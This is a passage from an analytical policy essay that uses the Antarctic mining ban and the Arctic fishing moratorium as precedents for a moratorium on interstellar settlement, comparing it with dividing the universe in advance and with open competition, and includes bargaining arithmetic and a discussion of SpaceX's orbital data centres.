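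Australia and France proposed comprehensive environmental protection instead, and governments adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) in Madrid two years later. Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The Protocol took effect in January 1998, after all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 had ratified it. A party that suspects another of breaking the ban can go to arbitration, but the tribunal may not rule on anything within Article IV of the Treaty, so the question of sovereignty stays frozen even during a dispute over mining.

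### What changes in 2048

The mining ban has no end date, and no review is automatically due in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* corrects both common misconceptions. From 14 January 2048, any country with a vote may call a review conference, which can change the Protocol without unanimity at the voting stage. Article 25 sets out the two routes for changing the Protocol.

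| | By unanimity, at any time | At a review conference, from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | All countries with a vote, now 29 | A majority of all parties, including 20 of the 26 that had a vote in 1991 |
| Ratifications needed | All 29 | Three-quarters of the countries with a vote, including all 26 |
| Binding rules for mining | Must be in force before the ban ends | Must be part of the proposed change |
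| If ratification stalls | The ban continues | After three years, any party may give two years' notice and leave the Protocol |

The second route is only slightly easier. Each of the 26 can still block the change by refusing to ratify it, and only the three countries that gained a vote later lose that power. (The three-quarters rule adds nothing until at least 35 countries have a vote.)

The exit clause, which the United States insisted on during the negotiations, matters more. A country can use it only after a conference has adopted a change to the ban that includes rules for mining, and that change has then failed to take effect for three years. Any seven of the 26 could block a change by voting together, so the seven claimants could do it alone. Critics describe the clause as a right to walk out and mine from 2048, but even if a conference met and voted that year, no country could leave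 by this route before 2053.

For someone drafting a space moratorium, the most useful part of the mining ban is the condition that the ban lasts until binding rules replace it. The 1969 seabed moratorium had a similar condition but no legal force. The mining ban has both, and a space moratorium could too.

### Surveys, krill and vetoes

Russia's state mineral explorer, Rosgeo, has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica for oil and gas since the ban took effect, and claims to have identified about 500 billion barrels' worth. Rosgeo calls the surveys legal science, but Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, calls them prospecting, which the Protocol forbids. Walters, in *US Senate chair*, reports that Russia joined in reaffirming the ban in 2023 and that the United States imposed sanctions on Rosgeo's survey ship about half a year later. In February 2026 the chair of the Senate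 Foreign Relations Committee accused Russia of violating the treaty, but no government had formally raised the surveys at the treaty's annual meeting.

Other evidence suggests Russia wants to keep the option of mining. A draft document that Daily Maverick (2025) describes would not rule out using Antarctic minerals in the "indefinitely remote future". Russia also arrested a Ukrainian marine biologist, Leonid Pshenichnov, shortly before talks on Antarctic conservation in October 2025. Ukrainian officials told Walters that the original charges included threatening Russia's hydrocarbon interests in Antarctica, though prosecutors later changed them.

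The dispute shows a risk in MacAskill's exception for scientific missions to other stars. Oil companies and geologists can use the same seismic data, so observers cannot tell a survey ship's purpose by watching it. Russia has also lost little by endorsing the ban, because it can describe whatever it does as scientific research.

Decision-making has become harder as well. Every country with a vote can block a decision, and several did so at the annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026. The meeting considered giving votes to Canada, Belarus and Türkiye but admitted none of them. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) explains how the Canadian and Belarusian applications became linked after Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukraine has a vote, and Belarus supported the invasion. Russia and China, meanwhile, questioned whether Canada did enough research.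 They also opposed special protection for emperor penguins, according to *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (Jiji Press, 2026).

The commission that manages fishing around Antarctica has similar trouble. In October 2026 it failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine reserve, amid pressure to expand the catch (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the members could not agree on protecting the western Antarctic Peninsula. They had earlier allowed a rule to expire that spread the catch of krill, a small crustacean, over several areas. Several governments blamed China and Russia for this and said it had led to the region's highest krill catch in decades, according to minutes quoted by Daily Maverick (2026).

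The Hiroshima meeting deadlocked over the most disputed proposals, but it created two new specially protected areas, as Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports. No government has made a new claim, started a mine or left the treaty. The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the meeting that the system's core is rotten. Because the system works by consensus, one country can stop the others from lifting a permanent ban, but it can also block the renewal of a rule that expires. MacAskill prefers laws that lapse unless governments renew them, which would put a moratorium in the same position as the krill rule.

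### A fishing ban before there was any fishing

The high seas around the North Pole cover about 2.8 million square kilometres. Ice used to keep fishing boats out, but in parts of the area it now melts in summer. In 2018 the five countries with surrounding coasts (Canada, Norway, Russia, the United States, and Denmark on behalf of Greenland and the Faroe Islands) signed an agreement with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union to keep their commercial fishing fleets away until they knew more. The agreement took effect in June 2021.

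The signatories had already seen one fishery collapse before governments agreed on rules for it. In the 1980s, many foreign fleets fished for pollock in the Donut Hole, an area of high seas in the middle of the Bering Sea. The catch reached about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 and had collapsed by 1992. In 1994, governments agreed on a convention to manage the fishery, but the stock has never recovered enough for them to reopen it.

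The Arctic agreement lets the parties license commercial fishing only under conservation measures that they or a regional fisheries body have adopted. The parties run a joint research programme to find out which fish live in the area and whether boats could catch them sustainably. They meet at least every two years to review the results and can then decide whether to negotiate a permanent fisheries body. They may also allow limited exploratory fishing under agreed rules if it serves the research.

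The agreement lasts for 16 years, until June 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless any one party objects. The Antarctic mining ban is harder to end, because a single party can block its removal. A party can also leave the fishing agreement with six months' notice. These weak terms probably made signing easier, and none of the ten parties has left. But the agreement has not yet been seriously tested, since nobody has found a fish stock worth a long voyage through ice. It shows that rivals can agree on a ban early and that research can start before the industry does, but it doesn't show whether they would keep to the ban once the fish arrived.

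### Why these freezes held

Low profits were probably the main reason for restraint. Nobody has shown that a mine under the Antarctic ice would be profitable, and fishing companies had no Arctic business to lose. Restraint has weakened for Antarctic krill, which boats already catch at a profit and which many of the same governments also manage by consensus. The comparison is imperfect because the krill rule needed renewal and the mining ban does not.

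It also helped that few countries could have broken the rules. Twelve governments, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty. The ten Arctic signatories included every country on the surrounding coasts and several with large distant-water fleets. Cheating would also have been slow and visible, because a mine needs a port, fuel and years of construction. Other governments would have had time to inspect it, impose sanctions or refuse to buy what it produced.

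A space race after advanced AI might meet the first of these conditions in a narrow sense, because a probe sent to another star would earn its owners nothing for many years. But Antarctic ore stays in the ground while governments wait, whereas a power that waits while its rival launches might permanently lose a star system. If probes needed much of the Sun's energy, few powers could launch them at first, though an industrial explosion could spread the means to build them within years. Inspectors could visit factories and launchers in the Solar System, but they could not follow a probe after it left.

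Article IV would be much less effective in space. A base in Antarctica helps a claim only if other governments give it weight, so requiring them to ignore it removes most of the reward. A settler able to defend a star system keeps it whether or not anyone recognises the title. In the formula above, q, the chance that rushing pays off despite the freeze, would then depend on whether the settler could hold what it had taken, rather than on whether the treaty collapsed. If defence is as strong as Wiblin expects, q could be close to one. A clause modelled on Article IV could still deter governments from planting flags and filing claims, but it would have to be combined with a way to stop settlers from launching.

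## Choosing between a moratorium, prior division and open competition

Governments could forbid settlement of other stars for now, divide the stars before anyone leaves, or let people take what they can. A moratorium requires the least knowledge, but it works only if everyone able to launch obeys it. With prior division, governments can promise wary rivals a share, but somebody has to honour that promise for billions of years. Open competition needs no agreement, but its appeal depends on whether many groups can take part.

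| | Moratorium | Prior division | Open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments must know first | Which craft could found a settlement | What the shares are worth and who counts as an owner | Nothing |
| Who must agree | Everyone able to launch | Everyone able to launch, now or later | Nobody |
| What someone must enforce | A ban on departures from one star system | Boundaries across the reachable universe, indefinitely | Nothing, though owners must defend themselves |
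| Cost if the rule fails | A race between groups that have had time to prepare | A race, plus disputes over shares already promised or sold | No rule to fail |
| What becomes permanent | A tiny loss of galaxies, and the ban itself if a few members can block its repeal | The shares, once their owners settle them | Whatever the winners take |

Agreement is the hardest requirement for a moratorium to meet. On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued a declaration asserting American aspirations to settle "the solar system and beyond" (Smith 2026, *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*). A temporary ban is compatible with that aim, but it would require the United States to give other governments a say in when to pursue it. Prior division would at least offer the United States a share of space in return.

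### Tradable shares in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a plan for dividing space. In this scenario, the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040, and governments then use its advice to work out who gets what. The team moved the details to an epilogue and a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they worried that policymakers in Washington would find a discussion of galaxy auctions too strange.

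The plan widely distributes claims to distant resources and lets people trade them, even for assets on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* reports several refinements that the project considers. Owners might have to wait before selling, which the project calls somewhat paternalistic. A tenth of all resources could go to people who had behaved altruistically. Governments could also release resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on.

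Releasing the universe for ownership in stages could let each generation avoid repeating its predecessors' mistakes, and almost nothing would be lost at first. Suppose a tenth were released after ten years, another tenth after 100 years, and so on, with each release coming ten times as late as the one before. After a million years, six-tenths of the universe would have owners, and expansion would have carried only one part in 5,000 out of reach. The ninth release would come after a billion years, when about a fifth of the galaxies would be out of reach, so the later releases would have to come sooner than on this schedule.

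It is unclear how many people would sell. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post that announced the scenario, put each person's share at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which is two galaxies on Ord's count. The commenter doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, and present wealth supports this. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion, or $50,000 for each of ten billion shares. If owners held out for $500,000 per share, buyers could get only a tenth of the shares even if they spent all of that wealth.

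*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* expects much more selling, and compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian industry after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. But many of those sellers needed the money. In *AI 2040*, a yearly citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person by 2035, so recipients would not have to sell, though they might still do so because they had no use for a galaxy.

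### Permanent shares and permanent inequality

The same critic argues that cosmic inequality would matter more than inequality in houses or cars. Beyond a certain size, a bigger house adds little to anyone's life. But a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and in the long run energy determines how long a mind can keep running. The owner of one galaxy would live an extremely long time, but only about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when advanced AI arrived.

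Expecting this outcome could also do harm now. People who believe they will permanently keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives have reason to take reckless bets and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains. AI Futures Project itself warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic doubts that rewarding altruism would offset these incentives, because people would learn to satisfy whatever test the judges used.

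One remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. United States law already bars people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits. The rule would stop a few buyers from accumulating galaxies, but owners could no longer correct a bad division by trade, as Spain and Portugal did when they settled their dispute over the Moluccas. Owners could also get around the rule, for instance by hiring a company to run a galaxy and letting the company keep nearly all the output.

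The critic's other remedy is to allot space by distance. Governments would assign everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a later contest or civic process. At the star density in Sandberg's model, the first shell would contain about 17 million stars, or one for every 600 people. Those stars are a negligible part of the reachable universe, but they matter most in a race because whoever held them could use them to build faster probes. A cautious version would therefore assign the nearest stars last or not at all.

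Later rounds would require a rule for who counts as a person. One reader pointed out that people could win these rounds by copying themselves, or by quickly raising descendants who shared their aims, and suggested treating all copies of a person as one claimant. Notes from a Foresight Institute discussion of property rights in space describe a similar problem with counting countries. When governments divided up radio frequencies, each country got one slot, which gave small states far more bandwidth than they needed, and they could sell the surplus. According to the notes, a headcount of people would have to be instantaneous to prevent gaming.

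Another reader doubts that early inequality would last. They expect redistribution to become popular after superintelligence, because people now defend inequality as a reward for work or as something markets need, and neither defence would apply once machines did the work. Many people also oppose redistribution because they hope to be rich one day, and they would have to give up that hope. A more pessimistic reader replied that the rich would use their wealth to get laws that made them richer still. If so, redistribution would have to come before anyone's share was large enough to buy a government.

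The commenter who doubted that people would sell also objected that wide distribution would give large parts of the universe to religious and secular fanatics. A defender of the plan answered that Europeans once fought wars over religion and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most alternatives. The defender added that the plan's rules against slavery and torture would apply everywhere, that governments could add a right to leave, and that no dogma was likely to last unchanged for more than a few thousand years. Someone else asked what would happen if believers told their AI systems to keep them faithful. The defender conceded that some would, but expected them to hold only a small part of space. The disagreement matters because nobody could take a share back from a community that had settled it and frozen its beliefs.

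Readers also questioned why negotiators with superintelligent advisers would divide the universe before asking those advisers what a good future looked like. One of the scenario's authors agreed that using AI to solve such problems was "basically the right move", and said the team had described a division to be concrete. The author added that it might be very hard to build AI with enough philosophical competence. Both answers favour waiting, since good advice should come before the division and nobody should permanently assign galaxies using advice that may be bad.

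### Whether anyone would honour a share

The essay *On owning galaxies* argues that present property would not survive the arrival of superintelligence. Property depends on somebody with enough power to protect it, and a superintelligence would have more power than any owner, court or state. The essay compares human owners to the Aztecs, who lost their gold when a stronger power wanted it. Several superintelligences might respect one another's property to avoid war, but humans would not be parties to that arrangement. Even an AI that obeyed the letter of the law could persuade people to sign everything away. And an AI that cared about everyone would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

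Some readers thought the essay too quick to dismiss the possibility that existing institutions will continue. Developers already try to make AI follow a published specification and obey the law. If they succeed, those institutions could survive, partly because the people in charge benefit from them and partly because nobody would have time to design replacements. Another reader argued that respect for possession is older than any state. Animals that yield to whoever arrived first avoid damaging fights, and wolf packs keep to strict boundaries. Powerful AI systems might respect even weak owners' claims to avoid undermining a convention they use among themselves.

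Such a convention might protect a person's house. It would be much harder to maintain if the claim covered a billion stars that the AI could use. *Dos Capital*, an essay on the idea that today's investors could end up owning galaxies, lists other conditions for that to happen. Humans would have to remain the main holders of capital and invest sensibly while machines outthought them. Governments would have to redistribute little, and everyone would have to respect property claims of any size indefinitely.

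All three rules fail if a hostile superintelligence takes over. The choice between them matters more if AI obeys people but only a few people control it. In that case, a moratorium has to hold only until it expires, but a division has to last as long as anyone wants to use a share, including long after the weaker owners can no longer enforce their claims.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a minimal AI enforcer as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. One commenter argued that there was no need to prevent premature claims, because if Britain had once given up parts of Canada for a claim to the whole Milky Way, other countries would by now ignore the claim, given how little presence Britain has in space. That seems right for claims that nobody acts on, but a probe can settle a place whether or not other countries recognise the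 claim. The example is a stronger objection to prior division, because it suggests that a share will last only if its owner could do some harm to anyone who took it.

### The case for leaving space open

Supporters of open competition would see that fragility as a reason not to divide space at all. Forethought describes and rejects a libertarian vision of "galactic anarchy" in which huge numbers of people set up different societies under different governments. If defending a star takes far fewer resources than conquering one, each society could rule itself without much fear of its neighbours. A founder's mistake would also affect only one settlement, unlike a mistake in a universal treaty.

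Open competition also needs no enforcer with power over every settlement. Forethought, which wants an AI overseer on each probe, accepts that nobody should trust any present government with the surveillance this would require, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It is glad that no past government could make its laws permanent. Open competition requires no treaty dividing the universe this century. Such a treaty might lock in moral errors as serious as those in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas.

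The waste might also be smaller than critics fear. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that extra material resources bring diminishing benefits, so advanced civilisations may on the whole have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies. Most groups would then take what they needed and leave the rest. But in a race, the few groups that did want entire galaxies would take whatever the others left.

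The larger problem is that open competition produces diversity only if there are many competitors. Forethought warns that seizing unowned resources within the Solar System, which could increase a country's available energy a billionfold, might turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. One country or company could then settle the universe with copies of a single society, and its rules would apply everywhere even though nobody had written a bad rule.

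Independent settlements would also lose the benefits of trade. Forethought imagines Earl, who lives on Earth and wants copies of himself to exist, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy and wants matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Each could devote some of his resources to the other's aim. But from Earth, computers running copies of Earl would probably look much like computers producing happiness, and news that Andy had cheated would take more than two million years to arrive. Without someone on site whom both trusted, they would probably not trade.

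Open competition is most attractive when many groups can launch at about the same time, defence is strong, and a reckless settlement can harm only itself. An industrial explosion makes the first condition doubtful, and the last depends on physics that nobody yet understands.

### When rivals would rather share than race

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for bargaining early because a sure 20 per cent of everything is better than a 20 per cent chance of getting it all. This argument applies to both moratoriums and divisions. Its strength depends on how quickly extra resources become less valuable to a side as it gains more, and on how likely each side thinks it is to win.

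Suppose a party values a share x of the universe at u(x) = x^a. If a = 1, twice as much is twice as good. If a = ½, a share has to be four times as large to be twice as good, and if a = ¼, sixteen times as large. A party with a chance p of winning everything, and otherwise nothing, should accept any sure share s for which

s^a > p, or s > p^(1/a).

The table gives the smallest share worth accepting.

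| Chance of winning | Linear (a = 1) | a = ½ | a = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

A bargain is possible if the two sides' minimum shares add up to less than the whole. Two evenly matched rivals with a = ½ need 25 per cent each, which leaves half the universe to spare. If one of them values resources linearly, it needs 50 per cent and the other still needs 25, so they can agree, but the linear side will get at least half. If both are linear, their minimums add up to exactly 100 per cent, and sharing gains them nothing unless racing risks losses. For example, a 10 per cent chance that the race destroys everything would lower each minimum to 45 per cent and make a deal possible again.

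Two sides can still reach a bargain when one is ahead, if they agree about who is ahead. With a = ½ and odds of 80 to 20, the leader needs 64 per cent and the follower only 4. But if each believes it has an 80 per cent chance, they need 128 per cent between them, and no division can satisfy both. If a were ¼, they would need only 82 per cent and could still agree. Two overconfident governments might therefore race even though both would prefer to share if they knew the true odds.

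The United States may already have reason for confidence. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) explains how SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. If launch capacity decided the race, the last row of the table would apply, and even a United States with steeply diminishing returns would demand at least 96 per cent. The follower might still accept the remainder, since 4 per cent of Ord's galaxies is 800 million. But a country's share of launches is a poor estimate of its chance of winning, because rivals could jam or hack American systems or attack launch sites, and China might pull ahead in industry on Earth.

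The odds can also change quickly. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent, the faster one is about nine times as large after ten years. Astral Codex Ten gives this example to explain why *AI 2040* confines the fastest growth to zones that both countries monitor.

Changing odds are a particular problem for a moratorium. A leader with a = ½ might have an 80 per cent chance of winning today but expect an even contest by the time a ban ends. If the whole universe is worth 1 to this leader, racing now is worth 0.8, waiting and then racing is worth 0.5, and waiting for an equal division is worth about 0.71. It will refuse the moratorium unless it is guaranteed at least 64 per cent of the universe. It would have accepted an equal division before it took the lead, when its chance of winning was 50 per cent.

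These figures assume everyone keeps the bargain. Suppose a party thinks others will honour its share with probability q, and that otherwise it will get nothing. It then accepts only if q × s^a > p. With a = ½, an evenly matched rival offered half the universe needs to be at least 71 per cent sure of getting it. A linear rival would have to be completely sure. Better verification can therefore do more for an agreement than a larger share.

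Nobody knows which value of a describes real governments. It may be low, since their citizens could not use up even one galaxy, but people who want to live as long as physics allows would have a higher value. A government might also care more about keeping a rival from dominating it than about the size of its own share, which would make an equal division more attractive than the formula implies.

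### Combining the rules

On these numbers, the best choice appears to be a moratorium that guarantees each major party a minimum share and leaves the rest undecided. For two even rivals with a = ½, guaranteeing each slightly more than 25 per cent would make signing better than racing, even if they expected nothing from the remainder. Later generations could then allocate almost half the universe with better knowledge. The guarantees should be fractions of whatever governments eventually release, because nobody yet knows enough about particular galaxies to assign them by name.

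Minimum shares would also give members a reason to stay. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before collapsing, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Under a moratorium alone, a country that leaves loses only the other members' restraint. With minimum shares, it would also lose its guaranteed share, provided that the remaining members could withhold it.

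A moratorium without guarantees makes most sense while nobody knows who will lead and governments are still learning quickly about AI and physics. Once a leader emerges, the moratorium may have to guarantee the leader a share to keep it from leaving. A full division makes sense only if the moratorium is about to collapse, because a rough division would be better than a race. Even then, governments could release a tenth at a time and forbid sales of the first shares until people understood what they were selling.

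Guarantees need limits on what owners may do with their shares. *Carving up the future*, a forum post that uses the Treaty of Tordesillas as a warning against hasty division, recommends starting with outcomes that nearly everyone wants to rule out. Its examples include immortal sadistic dictators, people forced to live forever, a stagnant monoculture everywhere, and minds built to lie about whether they are suffering. Rivals could agree on this list without deciding who gets which galaxy, and the same list would apply under any of the three rules.

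The post also recommends publishing drafts early, because negotiators in a hurry borrow existing language. The first Geneva Convention began with a Swiss businessman who saw the aftermath of a battle and wrote a book with concrete proposals. A committee of five took them up and organised the international conference. For a moratorium, the equivalent would be draft clauses that set minimum shares and rule out certain outcomes, written before any government knows whether it will be asking for 25 per cent or demanding 96.

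## Defining the forbidden act

A draft clause has to distinguish an attempt to claim the universe from ordinary space industry, and for a long time both would use the same machines. JordanStone, the forum writer who wants to ban interstellar travel, imagines how one company might gain control of the Sun's energy. Advanced AI speeds up robotics, governments build bases on the Moon, and one or two firms come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them powers its mines with solar panels made from asteroid material, then uses the extra power to mine material for more panels. It has a lead of about five years, and nobody can catch up. He asks readers when the outcome became inevitable.

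No step in this story breaks an obvious rule. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects solar energy in orbit around the Sun. American law lets companies sell what they mine in space, and two firms, AstroForge and Karman+, have each raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in their paper for Forethought that a clear rule would still be useful, because other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if a resource grab plainly violated international law.

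### What companies are planning

SpaceX has proposed the largest project that comes close to the forbidden act. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' radio links, to approve up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres for AI. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all its star's energy.

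The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the satellites will be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. Together they would generate 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). That is about 0.6 per cent of the 20 terawatts that humanity uses, but only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output. The constellation's power would have to double about 42 times to reach a thousandth of the Sun's output.

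Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX must deploy a tenth of the satellites by November 2035 and all of them by November 2040. Growing tenfold in five years means doubling every 18 months. If SpaceX kept up that pace after 2040, it would reach a thousandth of the Sun's output just after 2100. If it instead doubled every month, as in the faster versions of an industrial explosion, it would take three and a half years.

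SpaceX has also described larger plans. Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC Filings Outline Orbital AI Data Centers Built on Optical Mesh* covers a scenario in which a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne, add 100 gigawatts annually. SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre* reports that in June the company set out a plan to make satellite components on the Moon and launch them with a mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to take Mercury apart needs much the same equipment.

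The FCC's conditions cover radio spectrum, interference and deployment deadlines, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The FCC did not consider how much sunlight one company should be able to collect, and it held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The deadlines push companies to build sooner. An operator normally has to launch half its satellites within six years and the rest within nine, so that it cannot hoard a licence. SpaceX asked for an exemption and got a looser schedule. Governments that wanted to slow the growth of space industry would have to change licensing rules that now penalise delay.

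Other companies will want the same treatment. Smith cites a list of nine firms, five of them American, that plan orbital data centres. Asteroid mining is much less advanced. AstroForge lost contact with its Odin probe soon after launching it towards an asteroid in February 2025.

### Whether the edge of the Solar System is too late

JordanStone divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone might gain control of Earth through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, the second stage is a contest for the Sun's energy. If nobody wins that either, the third is a contest for the stars. A ban that begins at the edge of the Solar System covers only the third stage, so it may come too late.

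He writes that a thousandth of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth, but this figure needs correcting. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a thousandth of its output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, or about 19 billion times what humanity uses. If the collectors converted only a third of the light into power, the multiple would still be about 6 billion. If "Earth" means the sunlight that reaches the planet, the multiple is only about 2 million. The corrected multiple of human energy use strengthens his case.

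He is right that a thousandth of a swarm is most of the way to a whole one. Starting from one square kilometre of panels, it takes about 58 doublings to surround the Sun at Earth's distance. The builder collects a thousandth of the Sun's light after about 48 of them and needs only ten more to collect the rest.

How much a head start matters depends on how fast the industry grows. If two builders grow at the same rate, with a doubling time d, and one starts L years earlier, the first is always larger by a factor of

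2^(L/d).

A one-year lead makes the first builder 15 per cent larger than a rival if industry doubles every five years, twice as large if it doubles every year, and about 4,000 times as large if it doubles every month. In JordanStone's example, the collectors multiply about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that took four years to notice a $500 million project would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The leader could also place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

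One commenter thought a secret project of this kind was implausible because most of the technology doesn't exist. The commenter likened the gap between today's papers on using lunar material and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory, and said that building such a factory quickly would take an effort larger than Apollo. Another commenter argued that a one-year lead would be decisive, and that this is why no faction with the technology would let a rival have one.

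The researcher Tom Davidson questioned the model from the other direction, suggesting that growth on Earth alone might be enough to make one actor dominant. Humanity's energy use could double around 13 times before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth, although waste heat would become a serious problem first. His argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, an economy with a six-month lead will be about 25 times as large as its rival when it finishes its thirteenth doubling. With a constant doubling time of one year, it would be only 1.4 times as large.

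JordanStone accepts that the second stage may turn out not to matter much. He adds that a country losing on Earth could put everything into space and overtake the leader, because energy use could double about 31 more times after reaching the total sunlight that falls on Earth. Neither JordanStone nor Davidson has shown which stage will decide the outcome. But if either is right, a drafter who wants several powers to survive until interstellar travel is possible also needs a rule for industry inside the Solar System. Davidson's scenario would also require limits on Earth, which no space treaty can supply.

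### Five tests and their mistakes

A drafter could define the forbidden act by where a craft goes, what it can do, how large the project is, why someone is doing it, or whether anyone claims a right. Using any one of these tests alone leads to serious mistakes.

| Test | Dangerous act it allows | Harmless act it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Destination: leaving the Solar System | One company's Dyson swarm | Another Voyager |
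| Capability: self-copying | A probe that receives the missing designs by radio after launch | A self-sufficient town on Mars |
| Scale: energy, mass or number of craft | A 30-gram replicator | A giant sunshade to cool Earth |
| Purpose: anything but science | A settlement registered as a research station | A private probe carrying someone's ashes |
| Legal effect: making a claim | A probe that fills a star system and claims nothing | A novelty deed to a star |

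Destination is the easiest to measure, if the rule uses speed instead of a boundary. Voyager 1 left the Sun's bubble of charged particles in 2012, but it may need another 30,000 years to pass the most distant comets that orbit the Sun. A craft will escape the Sun if its speed v at distance r satisfies

v² > 2GM/r,

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. At Earth's distance the threshold is 42 kilometres a second. The speed test has a gap, because a self-copying machine could spread slowly from comet to comet without ever reaching escape speed. A maximum distance for such machines would close it.

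The capability to self-copy is closest to what proponents of a moratorium fear, but it is a matter of degree. Suppose a factory can make a share c of its own mass from local material and has to import the rest. Each tonne of imports then supports 1/(1 − c) tonnes of factory, which is 10 tonnes if c is 90 per cent, 100 tonnes at 99 per cent and 1,000 tonnes at 99.9 per cent. Engineers raise c to save on launches, so a company could approach self-copying just by cutting costs. A test of capability also has to cover what a craft could do later, because its owners could send it better software during the flight.

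Purpose is a poor test because one project can have several. In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) explained the million satellites as a way to meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity", and the same passage did not mention the grander ambition of the January application. Both purposes may be sincere. Owners can also change their minds during a voyage that lasts decades. MacAskill's exception for verified scientific missions would work better if inspectors checked whether a craft carried equipment that its stated purpose did not require, such as a smelter on a telescope.

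SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* provides another example of how a ban on claims can fail to prevent physical occupation. The company told the FCC that it would not seek priority or protection from interference for its radio links, so there was "no risk of warehousing". That argument is reasonable for frequencies, but a million satellites take up room in orbit whatever their owner claims. Collectors close to the Sun would likewise block light from reaching everyone behind them without any claim. A ban on claims is still worth including because it would stop governments from stockpiling claims on paper before a negotiation.

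Defining the ban by scale works badly for probes but better for industry. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill lists the number of objects sent into orbit among the things governments could regulate. By that measure, Starmind would be a million times more serious than one self-replicating probe bound for another star. Energy is a better measure inside the Solar System, because nobody can build much of a Dyson swarm without collecting a great deal of sunlight.

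### Thresholds and the arithmetic of doubling

Rules that take effect only once a threshold is crossed would not restrict what companies do today. One such threshold, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Another is the start of an intelligence explosion, which they suggest marking by an event such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers.

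The 1 per cent threshold depends on what counts. The usual industry totals include satellite television and navigation devices, and by that measure the space economy is already at about half of 1 per cent. Growth in sales of navigation equipment could therefore trigger a rule meant for asteroid mines. If the threshold is instead 1 per cent of humanity's energy use, it is about 200 gigawatts, and Starmind alone would reach more than half of that. The energy collected would have to double about 41 more times to reach a thousandth of the Sun's output, so a trigger at 200 gigawatts is early enough to give warning but too early for strict limits.

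Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, instead propose that humanity develop no more than one-eighth of the Solar System and leave the rest as wilderness. This limit would still allow extensive development, because an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated reserves of iron ore. They choose an eighth because use would then need to double only three more times, to a quarter, a half, and then everything, to exhaust the Solar System's resources.

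If resource use grows by about 3.5 per cent a year, it doubles every 20 years. Elvis and Milligan calculate that humanity would reach an eighth of the available resources in about 400 years and would then have 60 years before they ran out. Four hundred years is 20 doublings, or roughly millionfold growth. The next table keeps the number of doublings the same but changes how fast they happen.

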